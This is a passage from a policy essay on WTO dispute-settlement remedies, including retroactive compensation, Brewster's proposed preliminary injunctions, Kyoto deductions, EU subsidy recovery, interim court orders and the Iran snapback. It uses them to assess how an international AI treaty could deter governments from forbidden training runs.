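The ruling was also narrow, since it relied on wording that applies only to prohibited subsidies and left open what the DSU's general rule allows. Panels had ordered refunds under the GATT, but in an equally narrow field. Horn and Mavroidis (1999), in *Remedies in the WTO Dispute Settlement System and Developing Country Interests*, count five panels that told governments to repay illegal antidumping duties or duties meant to offset foreign subsidies. They note that these refunds rarely match the damage, because exporters pass some of the duty on to customers and start losing sales as soon as an investigation opens. Outside that field, panels were reluctant to order remedies for past harm. Norway had illegally awarded a contract for toll equipment in Trondheim, and the equipment was in place by the time the panel ruled. The panel asked Norway only to accept that it had broken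 the rules and to guarantee that it would not do so again.

Howe never repaid the full grant. In their June 2000 *Automotive Leather Subsidies Understanding*, the United States and Australia settled for A$7.2 million in installments over 12 years. At a 5 percent discount rate, that was worth about A$5.4 million at signing, or 18 percent of the grant. Adding the A$8.065 million that Howe had already repaid with the help of the loan brings the total to about half. Australia also promised not to subsidize car leather until 2012 and dropped its tariffs on unrelated goods, including outboard motors and microwave ovens. The trade minister, Mark Vaile, welcomed the end of the threat to "innocent Australian exporters", according to Scoop's *Australia settles long running trade dispute*.

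The settlement's enforcement clause may be more useful to the drafters of an AI treaty than the ruling. If one government accused the other of breaking the deal, the original panelists would arbitrate within 90 days, without appeal, and the United States could retaliate immediately. For missed repayments, the retaliation would be at least three times the unpaid amount. So two governments on good terms accepted a fast procedure and a penalty larger than the debt. But even this retaliation would end once Australia cured the breach.

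### Proposals to count past harm

Some WTO members have tried to make past harm count in every dispute. In 2002, during negotiations to revise the DSU, Mexico complained that a government could keep an illegal measure for years without any consequence. It proposed that arbitrators calculate retaliation from a date much earlier than the end of the grace period, such as the start of the dispute.

The amount of harm counted depends greatly on the starting date. In the earlier example of an illegal tariff that costs an exporting country $50 million a year, the harm by the end of the fifth year is $250 million counted from the first day, but only $50 million counted from the end of the grace period. If the exporter's government filed its complaint six months after the tariff began, the harm counted from the complaint is $225 million. Counting from the complaint captures most of the loss and rewards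 a government for complaining quickly.

Mexico would have kept retaliation as the remedy. In the same negotiations, the African Group and the least-developed countries asked for compensation in money, an idea first raised in the GATT by 1966. The trade lawyers Marco Bronckers and Naboth van den Broek developed it in a 2005 article, which the Indian research center CUTS CITEE summarized in *Financial Compensation in the WTO* (2007). By its account, they would let the winner choose between retaliation and cash. The cash would normally be a fixed annual sum, perhaps scaled to the size of the economies involved. It would be owed from the end of the grace period at the latest, which is no earlier than the WTO's present starting point. Bronckers and van den Broek argue for going further back, mainly because charging for past harm would discourage delay, but they treat this as a separate and more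 controversial step.

Financial compensation would help small countries most. Ecuador won the banana dispute and permission to retaliate, but it imported too little from Europe for ordinary trade sanctions to hurt. The arbitrators also let it suspend protection of European intellectual property, which would have allowed Ecuadorian winemakers to sell their red wine at home as Bordeaux. Bronckers and van den Broek doubt that this would have put much pressure on the European Commission. Li's *Participation of developing countries in the DSM of the WTO* also considers retroactive remedies and financial compensation, among six possible reforms, because developing countries have no redress for losses they accumulate during long proceedings.

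A government can impose tariffs without the other side's cooperation, but it cannot collect a fine from a country that refuses to pay. In the cotton dispute, the United States agreed to pay Brazil $147 million a year in assistance, but Brewster notes that it did so to keep Brazil from using the retaliation it had won the right to impose. A cash remedy for AI would need a similar threat behind it, or money that governments had deposited in advance.

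A more modest proposal would build on the leather ruling. *To the Issue of the WTO Dispute Settlement Practice on Subsidies* argues that panels may already use retroactive remedies under two articles of the subsidies agreement, one on prohibited subsidies and the other on subsidies that injure other members. Complainants would have to be willing to ask for these remedies, but the treaty would not need to change. The remedies would reach back to the day the subsidy was paid but would not cover tariffs, import bans or other measures that are not subsidies.

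WTO members have adopted none of these proposals.

### Why both rules have to change

Most scholars who want retaliation to cover past harm would still end it as soon as the losing government complies. To show why this would leave hit-and-run breaches unpunished, Brewster imagines three governments that have each broken a rule.

The first always meant to comply just before retaliation could begin. A larger bill makes no difference to it, because compliance cancels the bill.

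A government that never intends to comply pays more if past harm counts, so the remedy gap closes for it. But it gains little by ending the case sooner, since it can either pay less early or more later. It may well prefer to pay later if a different government will be in office by then.

The third government compares costs. Suppose it would give up its illegal tariff to avoid retaliation of more than $100 million a year. Under the present rules, it faces only $50 million a year and keeps the tariff. If arbitrators added the $250 million of past harm and spread it over four years, the retaliation would rise to $112.5 million a year, and the government would comply. Once it complied, it would no longer face retaliation for the $250 million. It would therefore have kept the tariff for five years without penalty, and would have had a good reason to prolong that period.

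The table applies four possible combinations of rules to the same tariff.

| What the remedy covers | Effect of compliance | Government that complies just before retaliation | Government that never complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm after the deadline (the WTO rule) | Ends the remedy | Pays nothing | Pays $50 million a year |
| All harm | Ends the remedy | Pays nothing | Pays $250 million, then $50 million a year |
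| Harm after the deadline | Stops further harm, but the bill remains | Pays $50 million | Pays $50 million for the fifth year, then $50 million a year |
| All harm | Stops further harm, but the bill remains | Pays $250 million | Pays $250 million, then $50 million a year |

Only the last combination charges both governments for all the harm they caused. Under the third combination, a government that complied by the end of the fourth year would still pay nothing, unless the effects of its breach continued after the deadline.

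Brewster finds that nearly all trade scholars want to keep the rule that sanctions end once the violator complies. Tariffs hurt the country that imposes them as well as its target, so keeping them after the target complies seems wasteful. That reasoning suits a sanction meant to end a breach, but not one meant to prevent it.

This matters for AI because a forbidden training run ends by itself. If a treaty counted past harm in the penalty but waived the penalty once the government deleted the model, a racing government would in practice face the outcome in the first row of the table, however large the penalty was on paper.

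### Honest mistakes and late complaints

Governments might avoid lawful policies if a mistake could bring years of liability. Brewster worries most about developing countries that want to try new policies. Such a policy may well be legal, but no panel has ruled on anything like it, and these countries have less trade with which to absorb sanctions if they are wrong. A treaty could meet this concern by imposing liability for past harm only when the breach was clear, or by letting governments ask for an opinion before they act.

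For AI, the concern is stronger for some rules than for others. Scher and colleagues propose a numerical limit on training. A company that stopped at half that limit to be safe would lose some performance, and supporters of the treaty would probably welcome that. The draft treaty also restricts certain kinds of research, where the boundary is harder to draw, so fear of liability could stop harmless or even protective work.

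Zimmermann (2012), in *The Neglected Link Between the Legal Nature of WTO Rules*, raises a related objection based on the kind of duty that WTO members accept. Most of their duties are obligations of result, which means that a panel examines what a measure does and ignores why the government adopted it. A government can therefore easily break a WTO rule in good faith, and Zimmermann expects poor countries with few trade lawyers to do so most often. By contrast, the International Monetary Fund's rule against manipulating exchange rates applies only to a government that acts for a forbidden purpose, so no one can break it in good faith. Schwartz and Sykes add that an honest defendant who litigates to the end helps everyone by getting an unclear rule settled.

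Zimmermann thinks an exemption for good faith, the obvious solution, would make little legal sense alongside rules that disregard intentions. It is also unclear whether honest violators need an exemption. The general law of state responsibility usually requires reparation whether or not the state meant any harm, and an exporter that has lost its market suffers the same loss even if the breach was a mistake.

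An AI treaty could more easily separate unknowing violations from deliberate ones. A government that did not know a company on its territory had hidden a training run could pay only for harm done after it learned of the run or ignored a warning from inspectors, while a government that ran the project itself would pay for all the harm. Disputes about what the government knew would make cases longer, though, which is a serious drawback when delay is already the main problem.

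Zimmermann also argues that governments choose which cases to bring and when. Suppose a small country adopts an illegal regulation by mistake. A richer trading partner notices at once but says nothing for three years, until an election brings in a government that wants to sue. Under the present rules, the delay adds nothing to what the small country owes. If it had to pay for harm from the first day, it would owe compensation for three extra years because of politics in the other country.

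Zimmermann suggests a short deadline for bringing claims, or an independent prosecutor within the WTO's secretariat who would bring cases in place of governments. Counting harm only from the date of the complaint, as in the earlier example, would solve the same problem with a smaller reform, since harm done while a complainant waited would not count. For AI, the count could start when an inspectorate issues a public notice of a suspected breach. Otherwise, a government might stay silent about a rival's violation to protect the intelligence source that revealed it, and the harm done during that silence would not count against the violator.

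The broadest objection is that governments facing larger penalties will promise less or refuse to join. Zimmermann considers the present system good for trade liberalization for this reason, and in *Strengthening the WTO by replacing trade retaliation with stronger informal remedies?* (2012) would even give up retaliation. An AI treaty needs the leading developers as members, so it could not ignore this objection. But a state that joined only because the penalties were weak would be a poor partner in an agreement meant to stop a race.

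### A bill for the next government

A retrospective remedy still comes at the end of the case, when the leaders who broke the rule may have left office. Brewster considers this one of the reform's two main drawbacks, the other being its effect on lawful policies.

Suppose, using the inputs from the earlier deterrence formula, that a measure brings a government $100 million a year and costs its partner the same amount. If the violator had to repay its partner's losses after four years with 5 percent interest, it would owe about $443 million. A perfectly patient government that was certain to be caught would gain nothing from the breach, because the repayment would cancel the benefits.

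Now give the government a 15 percent yearly risk of losing office and an 80 percent chance of having to pay. Its leaders value four years of benefits at about $275 million, since they may not be there to enjoy the later ones. They value the future repayment at only about $159 million:

443 × 0.8 × e^(−(0.05 + 0.15) × 4) ≈ 159

Full repayment with interest therefore offsets less than 60 percent of what the leaders expect to gain. Deterring them would require a payment of about 1.7 times the accumulated harm. The triple penalty in the leather settlement would be more than enough, provided the violator could still be made to pay when the time came.

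### Kyoto's deductions and Europe's refunds

Two systems outside the WTO do penalize past violations. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty signed in 1997, limited the greenhouse gases that industrialized countries could emit from 2008 to 2012. Under rules its members adopted in 2005, a country would lose 1.3 tonnes from the next period's allowance for every tonne it emitted over its limit. It would also have to submit a plan for getting back within its limit and would lose the right to sell allowances to others.

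A country that emitted 10 million tonnes too much would start the next period 13 million tonnes short, and nothing it did afterward would cancel the deduction. The extra 30 percent worked like interest, at about 5.4 percent a year over five years. On paper, this rule has both features that Brewster's argument requires.

But the deduction could hurt only a country that accepted a limit for the next period. Canada was heading far over its target when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave the treaty. Its withdrawal took effect a year later, before the members could settle the accounts for 2008–2012. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new limits, so they had no future allowance to lose. The countries that remained bound by their targets met them, some by buying spare allowances, and apparently no one had to apply the 1.3 rule.

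A similar deduction could work for small overruns under the kind of AI treaty Finke imagines, whose limits rise in steps. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations and a country allowed a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴, it might lose 6.5 × 10²³ from its next limit. That would be a fair penalty for careless counting, and no one would have to put a price on the harm. It would do little to deter a government that expected the forbidden run to make the next limit irrelevant. Such a government could also withdraw, as Canada did, and it would have much more at stake.

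The European Union recovers money more reliably. Member governments must notify the European Commission of a planned subsidy to a company and wait for approval before paying it. If a government pays illegally, the Commission orders it to recover the money from the company, with compound interest from the day the company received it. The order can cover payments made up to ten years earlier, and ending the subsidy does not cancel the debt. Unlike the leather panel, the Commission also uses interest to take back the benefit of having had the money.

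In the best-known case, the Commission found in 2016 that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax advantages worth up to €13 billion between 2003 and 2014, and ordered Ireland to recover the money. Ireland collected about €14.3 billion, including interest, in 2018 and kept it in a special account while the appeals continued. The European Court of Justice confirmed the order in September 2024, 21 years after the start of the period it covered. The remedy worked despite the delay because Apple remained rich, active in Europe and subject to its courts.

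Recovering an illegal subsidy is a strange way to sanction the government that granted it, because that government receives the money. Ireland nevertheless fought recovery for years because it wanted to remain attractive to foreign companies. Recovery mainly deters the recipient, which has less reason to accept an illegal subsidy if it will have to repay the money with interest.

An AI treaty could require governments to confiscate all the revenue a company had earned from a forbidden model, with interest, even after the company had deleted the weights. Investors would then have less reason to fund the training. This could restrain a commercial race, in which companies need outside money and foreign customers. But a secret government project has no investors to deter, and its gains are not money that anyone could confiscate.

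### Collecting a debt from a racing government

Arbitrators would have to estimate past harm in money before they could charge a racing government for it. Economists can estimate the sales lost to an illegal tariff. But a forbidden training run that causes no accident may cause other countries no measurable loss, even though it exposed them to serious danger and left them further behind. Horn and Mavroidis explain that reparation in general international law covers losses, including lost profits and interest, but excludes punitive damages. Under that rule, arbitrators might award almost nothing for the most dangerous breach of the treaty.

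A fixed price would avoid this problem. Bronckers and van den Broek's preset sums could become a charge for each forbidden run, rising with the number of operations above the limit. The treaty's members would have to agree on the price before they knew who would pay it, which might make agreement easier, but they disagree about the danger they would be pricing.

Collecting the payment is the harder problem. In the four-year example, the payment had to be about 1.7 times the accumulated harm. If there is a 20 percent chance that the violator can no longer be made to pay by the end of the case, the multiple rises to about 2.2. If that chance is 30 percent a year, as in the earlier table, it reaches about 76 percent after four years, and the multiple rises to about 7. These figures assume that the violator gains no more than its partner loses, which greatly understates the gain from a decisive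 capability.

Requiring payment for past harm is therefore useful against a violator that will still need foreign markets when the case ends, such as a government that seeks a modest commercial lead or one that doubts its project will succeed. Unlike the WTO's present remedy, it would give these governments a reason to hesitate before starting. It would not add to deterrence against a government confident of winning the race, because that government would expect never to have to pay.

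An unconditional debt could make a race harder to stop. Suppose a government is two years into a forbidden project and already owes $20 billion. Under the WTO's conditional rule, it could escape the sanction by abandoning the project. If it would still owe the debt after stopping, it could avoid paying only by winning. Each increase of 10 percentage points in its chance of winning would then be worth another $2 billion to it, on top of the value of the capability itself.

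A treaty could reduce this problem by cancelling most, but never all, of the debt for a government that stopped early, opened its laboratories to inspectors and handed over the weights. The discount would have to shrink quickly as the project advanced. If it stayed large until the end of the case, a government could plan on it from the start, just as it can now plan on complying at the last moment.

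## Interim orders and faster proceedings

A penalty imposed at the end of a case may come too late to be enforced against the violator. The alternative is to put pressure on the government during the case. National courts do this with preliminary injunctions, which order a defendant to stop the disputed conduct until the court decides whether it is legal. WTO rules require members to make such orders available in their own courts against infringements of intellectual property, but a WTO panel cannot issue one against a government. Brewster would give panels that power, and she prefers this reform to making violators compensate for past harm.

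### Brewster's preliminary injunction

The complaining government would request the order at the start of the panel stage. The panel would estimate each side's chance of winning. It would then multiply the complainant's loss if the measure stayed in force during the case by the complainant's chance of winning, and compare the result with the defendant's loss from suspending the measure multiplied by the defendant's chance.

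Suppose a tariff costs the exporting country $50 million a year, and suspending it would cost the importing country $60 million a year. If the panel gave the exporter a 60 percent chance of winning, the weighted losses would be $30 million for the exporter and $24 million for the importer, so the panel would order a suspension. At 50 percent, the losses would be $25 million and $30 million, and the panel would refuse.

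The order would state how much retaliation the complainant could impose if the defendant ignored it. The DSB would approve the order by reverse consensus, so the defendant could not block it. The defendant would then get a reasonable time to suspend the measure. If the defendant failed to do so, the complainant could retaliate immediately, in proportion to the harm it was suffering at the time. The panel could scale the amount to the complainant's chance of winning, which in the example would reduce it from $50 million to $30 million a year. Retaliation would end when the defendant suspended the measure or won the case.

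National courts usually grant an injunction only when the plaintiff's harm is irreparable, meaning that a judgment after trial could not make the plaintiff whole. Brewster would have panels presume irreparable harm in every WTO case. Markets do not return to their earlier state when an illegal measure ends, because subsidized companies have expanded in the meantime and foreign rivals have moved into other products or closed. The WTO also awards the winner no compensation for earlier losses, so even a complete victory does not repair them. The presumption would be even easier to defend for a forbidden AI training run, since deleting the model would not erase what its developers had learned.

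An early order would remove most of the profit from a hit-and-run breach. In the earlier example, a measure worth $100 million a year brought the government about $363 million over a four-year case. If the government had to suspend the measure after nine months, it would collect about $74 million. The leaders who broke the rule would also probably still be in office, since a 15 percent yearly risk of losing power gives them an 89 percent chance of lasting nine months. That is far higher than their chance of lasting through a case as long as the one over cotton.

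A defendant that had suspended its measure would want a quick ruling, because it would no longer gain from delay. Brewster adds that an early indication of the likely result could help a government persuade its industries to accept a settlement. A government that had adopted an unusual policy in good faith could suspend it and continue to defend it without accumulating liability.

Under her 2011 proposal, governments could not appeal the order immediately. This seemed a minor detail at the time, and she was willing to add an appeal if members worried about the quality of the orders. Now that the Appellate Body has no members, a right of appeal would let any defendant block the order by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. Even without that right, if the panel finally cleared the defendant, the complainant could block that ruling in the same way, and an injunction meant to last until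 the end of the case might never end. An interim order would therefore need an expiry date.

### Who pays for a mistaken order

Brewster says the proposal's major drawback is that a government could face sanctions before anyone had found it in breach, for a policy that turned out to be legal. She replies that the WTO cannot itself suspend a national policy, so the government could keep the policy and accept the retaliation. She thinks mistaken orders would probably do less harm than the remedy gap does now, though she concedes that nobody can be sure without trying the proposal.

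A plaintiff who wants an injunction from a national court normally has to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction proves unjustified. WTO members do not pay one another damages, so Brewster suggests that the complainant instead offer the defendant better trade access if the complaint fails, for about as long as the injunction was in force. The panel could count that offer when weighing the harms. Letting the cleared defendant retaliate would be the closest equivalent to a bond, but it would punish a complainant that had disobeyed no ruling.

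An interim order can restrict a defendant in a case that should not have gone ahead, as happened to Japan in a fishing dispute. In July 1999, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a court in Hamburg, to stop Japan from catching extra southern bluefin tuna under what Japan called an experimental program. The tribunal restricted the program 28 days later. Almost a year after that, the arbitrators appointed to decide the case concluded that they had no jurisdiction. They revoked the order but awarded Japan no compensation for the time it had been in force.

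Mistakes could be more common under an AI treaty, because an illegal training run could do far more harm than pausing a legal one. If a panel judged the first harm to be ten times the second, it would grant an order whenever the complainant had more than about a 9 percent chance of being right. Someone very worried about the danger might accept that. But a government that was behind in AI could then use weak complaints to slow the leader, and losing six months in a close race might matter far more to the leader than any later trade concession. Making orders expire quickly would limit the damage, as would barring a government whose complaint failed from requesting another order for some time.

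### Shortening the rest of the case

Brewster also proposes, more modestly, running the compliance panel and the arbitration over the amount of retaliation at the same time. At present, the winner usually waits for the compliance panel, and any appeal, before arbitrators set the amount. Under her proposal, the winner could start retaliating when the arbitrators finished, but would have to stop if the compliance panel found that the loser had complied. In the olives dispute, starting the arbitration when the grace period ended could have saved about 14 months out of almost seven years.

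Brewster hoped the Appellate Body would make this change by interpreting the treaty. It had just settled a related question that way in the hormone-treated beef dispute, ruling that the United States and Canada could keep their retaliation in place while a panel examined whether Europe's new rules complied. The body cannot rule while it has no members, and governments still usually agree to wait for a compliance ruling before retaliating. Indonesia had already started arbitration over European limits on palm-oil fuels when it signed one of these "sequencing agreements" with the EU on June 15, 2026. EEAS's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026) notes that the agreement requires the arbitration to stop.

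In 2019, James Bacchus, a former Appellate Body chairman, and Simon Lester proposed six changes for the Cato Institute:

- Let complainants skip consultations, perhaps with 30 days' notice instead of a 60-day wait.
- Stop defendants from blocking the first request for a panel, which costs several weeks.
- Hold one panel hearing instead of two.
- Drop the interim report, which adds about 48 days on average.
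- Appoint permanent panel chairs, since most panelists have other full-time jobs.
- Cut the grace period to between six months and a year, and allow one only when immediate compliance is impracticable.

The proposal aimed to shorten a case like the Korean washing machine dispute from more than four years and four months to between two and a half and three years. The savings it quantifies add up to roughly a year at most, so the target also depends on the single hearing and the permanent chairs, and the proposal acknowledges that the effect of the chairs is hard to quantify. These durations run only to the end of the grace period. A losing party that still refused to comply would then face a compliance panel and an arbitration.

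Mexico's proposals in the DSU negotiations would have shortened that last stage. Mexico suggested calculating the complainant's losses during the original case, so that both governments would know what non-compliance would cost before the DSB adopted the ruling. Its draft treaty text would have required the panel to include the figure in its report if a party asked. This could have saved most of the 19 months spent setting the amount in the olives dispute. Mexico also wanted panels to be able to recommend preventive measures when a breach threatened damage that would be hard to repair, which is close to Brewster's injunction.

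Appeals are the one stage that some governments have made faster. Under the MPIA, the substitute for the Appellate Body, arbitrators have 90 days to decide unless the parties agree to more. They can limit the length of submissions and ask the parties to drop weak claims. The first award, on Colombian duties on frozen fries, took 76 days, and the second took exactly 90. The second case was an EU complaint about Chinese court orders that stopped owners of telecommunications patents from suing abroad. The EU filed it in February 2022 and got the award in July 2025, so the whole case took 41 months despite the quick appeal.

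The MPIA now has 62 participants. Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists China, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom among them, but the United States has still not joined. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years and hope the MPIA will eventually cover every WTO member.

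### What WTO members are negotiating

None of this is close to becoming WTO law. Members have been trying to improve the DSU since the 1990s and have missed every deadline they set themselves. Maonera (2018), in *The Review, Improvement and Clarification of the WTO Dispute Settlement Understanding*, sorts the negotiations that began in 2001 into twelve themes, which include time limits, sequencing and effective compliance but not interim relief. On sequencing, members were moving in the opposite direction from Brewster, toward a rule that retaliation proceedings could normally begin only after a finding of non-compliance. Mexico itself told the WTO that proposals to make retaliation substantially easier had not won consensus.

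A later round of talks produced a draft text in February 2024. *The Uncertain Future of WTO Dispute Settlement* (Van den Bossche, 2024) discusses the draft's provisions on compliance, arbitration, panels and legal advice. The paper has no heading for interim relief either.

The WTO's general reform talks of 2026 do not deal with remedies. They have four tracks: decision-making, "foundational issues", development and fair competition (WTO, 2026). The fair-competition track has touched on compliance with WTO agreements, but mainly as it relates to transparency and the reports that governments must submit to the organization.

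Dispute settlement has a separate track, which the chair of the DSB restarted on June 23 (Kanth, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*, 2026). In September, members agreed that they first needed to relearn the system's history and what they had discussed after 2022 (Trade β Blog, *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement*, 2026). According to the WTO, the October session was about alternatives to litigation and making panel reports final, and November's was about access for poorer countries. The talks are at an early stage, so remedies could still come up. But Trade β Blog found no reported movement on any part of dispute settlement reform between December 2024 and September 2026 (*WTO reform talks from 2022*, 2026).

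### How fast other courts act, and who obeys

Some international courts already issue interim orders, usually called provisional measures. The International Court of Justice can issue them if it appears to have jurisdiction, the applicant's claimed rights are plausible, and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. Plausibility is easier to show than Brewster's likelihood of success. The law-of-the-sea tribunal applies similar conditions and can also issue orders to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The EU's Court of Justice has its own form of interim order for disputes under EU law.

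The table gives the time from request to order in seven well-known cases. The cases are not a random sample, and several are famous because the defendant disobeyed.

| Case | What the court ordered | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia v. France, 1973 | No nuclear tests that spread fallout over Australia | 44 | France held more tests that summer and the next |
| Germany v. United States (*LaGrand*), 1999 | A stay of execution for a German citizen | 1 | Arizona executed him the same day |
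| Australia and New Zealand v. Japan, 1999 | Limits on experimental tuna fishing | 28 | Arbitrators revoked the order in 2000 |
| Malaysia v. Singapore, 2003 | A joint expert study of Singapore's land reclamation | 33 | The two governments settled in 2005 |
| Ukraine v. Russia, law-of-the-sea tribunal, 2019 | Release of three naval vessels and their crews | 39 | Russia freed the crews in September and the ships in November |
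| Czech Republic v. Poland, EU court, 2021 | A halt to mining at the Turów coal mine | 84 | Poland kept mining and lost EU money |
| Ukraine v. Russia, International Court of Justice, 2022 | Suspension of the invasion | 18 | Russia continued the war |

A court can act within weeks, even in a dispute between major powers. In 2015–2018, choosing WTO panelists alone took 99 days on average. These courts are much faster largely because they have permanent judges, who can start work without the defendant's cooperation.

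Getting governments to obey is harder. The International Court of Justice settled in its 2001 *LaGrand* judgment that its interim orders are binding, but it cannot itself penalize a government that disobeys them. The UN Security Council can enforce the court's judgments, but lawyers disagree about whether it can also enforce interim orders. In any case, a permanent member such as the United States, China or Russia can veto enforcement.

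The French nuclear tests are the closest of these cases to an AI race. France was finishing a weapons program that it considered vital, denied that the court had jurisdiction and did not appear. The court issued its interim order in about six weeks, but France in effect ignored it and carried out two more rounds of atmospheric tests. In 1974, having completed the tests it needed, France announced that future tests would be underground. The court then dropped the case because Australia had got what it wanted, and France faced no penalty.

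A dispute over a Polish coal mine shows that a penalty for ignoring an interim order can be collected even when a government refuses to pay. In May 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to stop mining at the request of the Czech Republic, which feared for its groundwater. Poland refused, and in September the court imposed a penalty of €500,000 for each day it continued. Poland would not pay, so the European Commission deducted about €68.5 million from money it owed Poland. Poland and the Czech Republic settled in February 2022, which stopped the penalty from growing but did not cancel the amount already due.

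That penalty began during the case and remained payable after the settlement. Neither the DSU nor Brewster's injunction provides for both. It worked as a sanction because the EU could deduct it from the much larger sum Poland was due to receive from the EU budget, but the mine never closed. An AI treaty could do something similar by requiring members to deposit money in advance, though the deposit would have to be very large to worry a racing government.

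### The labor mechanism for Mexican factories

Trade law has one fast procedure, the "rapid response" mechanism in the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement, which applies to individual factories that deny workers the right to organize or bargain collectively. The United States can ask Mexico to review a factory, and Mexico has 45 days to do so. As soon as it makes the request, the United States may stop finalizing customs accounts for the factory's goods. The goods can still enter, but the importer no longer knows what duty it will owe. If the two governments cannot agree on a solution, a panel can investigate. If it finds against the factory, the factory's goods can lose their low tariffs, and the United States can block goods from repeat offenders.

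The United States first used the mechanism on May 12, 2021, against a General Motors truck plant in Silao, where there had been serious problems with a vote on the union contract. It suspended the customs accounts the same day. The two governments agreed on a plan after 57 days, and after 98 days workers voted again under observation and rejected the old contract. At Tridonex, an auto parts plant, the company agreed to provide severance and back pay three months after labor groups filed a complaint.

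A contested case takes much longer. In June 2023, the United States asked for a review of the San Martín mine, where a strike had begun in 2007, and again suspended the customs accounts. The first panel under the mechanism ruled in Mexico's favor 315 days later, and the mine's customers faced uncertainty until then. *Mexico Prevails in First USMCA RRM Panel Decision* (2024) explains that the panel limited the mechanism to Mexico's 2019 labor law and excluded earlier versions.

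The mechanism is quick partly because it puts pressure on a company with a great deal to lose. General Motors wanted to keep selling trucks in the United States, and Mexico's government supported the labor reform behind the complaint. An AI treaty could target a single data center or developer in the same way, for example by suspending its chip imports or foreign sales as soon as inspectors filed a complaint. That could work well against a company that depends on foreign customers, but it would do little against a military laboratory that sells nothing abroad and already has its chips.

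### An interim order against a training run

The next table gives estimates of how soon retaliation could begin after a complaint about a forbidden training run. One column adds Brewster's injunction to existing WTO procedure. It uses the 39 days between the panel request and the panel's establishment in the olives dispute, the average time for choosing panelists in 2015–2018, and the 28 days the tribunal needed in the tuna case. The other column is for a hypothetical AI treaty with permanent judges and no compulsory consultations. Both columns allow 10 days for approval, because the DSB needs that much notice for a meeting. The times allowed for suspending the run are guesses.

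| Step | WTO procedure plus an injunction | AI treaty with permanent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | None |
| Establishing the panel | 39 days | None |
| Choosing its members | 99 days | None |
| Hearing and interim order | 28 days | 28 days |
| Approval by the members | 10 days | 10 days |
| Time to suspend the run | 30 days | 14 days |
| Total | 266 days | 52 days |

Even the slower version would take under nine months, compared with 6.5 years in the cotton case. Using the earlier inputs, including the growing chance that the violator escapes the reach of sanctions, a sanction that arrives after 6.5 years must be about 46 times the gain to deter the violation. After 266 days, it must be about 1.9 times the gain, and after 52 days about 1.4 times. These multiples assume that the sanction applies whatever the violator does next. An injunction is gentler, because a government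 that suspends the run faces no penalty and keeps whatever it has learned so far.

Fifty-two days may still be too long. Suppose a training run takes 90 days. If inspectors discover it on day 30 and file a complaint immediately, retaliation could start on day 82, just before the run ends. If they discover it on day 45, the run will end a week before retaliation could start. The order would therefore also have to cover the finished model, forbidding anyone to use or copy it until the case ended. A government could more easily disobey that order in secret than an order to shut down a data center.

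A faster order would also leave the government able to disobey and accept the retaliation, as Brewster intends. An early penalty might be enough to deter a government that is nearly undecided, like the one in the example based on Roussel and colleagues' model. But a government that believed its survival depended on winning would probably disregard the order, as France did the one about its nuclear tests. Retaliation would have to follow a fixed scale of penalties, because a training run may cause no trade losses to measure.

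The judges would also need evidence within weeks. Trade cases rarely raise this problem, since governments publish their tariffs and usually their subsidies. A forbidden training run may be hidden, and the complainant may have only satellite pictures, records of chip purchases or intelligence reports that it does not want to show its rival. Judges would often have to refuse the order if the complainant had to show that it was likely to win, but would sometimes stop permitted projects if it needed only a plausible case.

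A treaty could reduce this problem by letting judges start with a smaller demand. In January 2020, 73 days after Gambia's request, the International Court of Justice ordered Myanmar to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence. The treaty's judges could similarly begin by ordering a government to keep its computing records and admit inspectors within a few days. An innocent developer could comply with little difficulty and be cleared quickly. A government with something to hide would probably refuse, but everyone could see the refusal. If the treaty made refusal itself a breach, retaliation could begin without proof of what the developer was doing.

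## Measures that act without waiting for a ruling

Even under a treaty with permanent judges, an interim order against a forbidden training run might take 52 days to have any effect. Four other designs can act sooner because nobody has to persuade a judge first. Sanctions can return automatically after a complaint. A government can forfeit a deposit it made when it joined. An agency can refuse permission for a training run, or suppliers can refuse to sell the chips for it. A rival can threaten to disrupt the project. All four act on less evidence than a court would require, so they will sometimes hurt a government that has kept its promises.

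### Snapback and the sanctions on Iran

In 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in a deal with the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain and Germany. In return, the UN Security Council agreed to lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. If Iran later cheated, any permanent member could veto new sanctions. The deal therefore included a rule known as snapback, which Just Security describes as a "veto-proof path" to restoring the old ones.

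Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) explains the procedure. A government that thinks Iran is seriously breaking the deal first goes to a joint commission, which has up to 35 days to resolve the matter. The government can then notify the Security Council, which has 30 days to adopt a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If no member has proposed one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If the Council doesn't adopt a resolution in time, the old sanctions return without any further decision.

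Under snapback, a permanent member that wants sanctions can veto the resolution that would prevent them. Similarly, a government that wins a WTO case can block a refusal to let it retaliate. But a complainant using snapback can act on its own judgment, without first winning a case as the WTO requires.

France, Britain and Germany used the rule on August 28, 2025. They told the Council that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. On September 19, a resolution to continue the relief got four of the nine votes it needed. Russia and China had drafted a six-month extension of the deal in August, but the Council rejected it on September 26 by nine votes to four. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, the sanctions were due to return on the evening of September 27,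 30 days after the notification.

Russia and Iran deny that the UN sanctions ever came back. Iran argued that the three European governments had lost the right to complain by breaking their own commitments, and Russia added that those governments had skipped the joint commission. A similar dispute arose in August 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. It said the Council's 2015 resolution still listed it as a participant, but most other Council members dismissed the attempt. Opponents of an automatic penalty can contest little except whether the right government triggered it in the right way, so an AI treaty would have to specify very precisely who can trigger a penalty and how.

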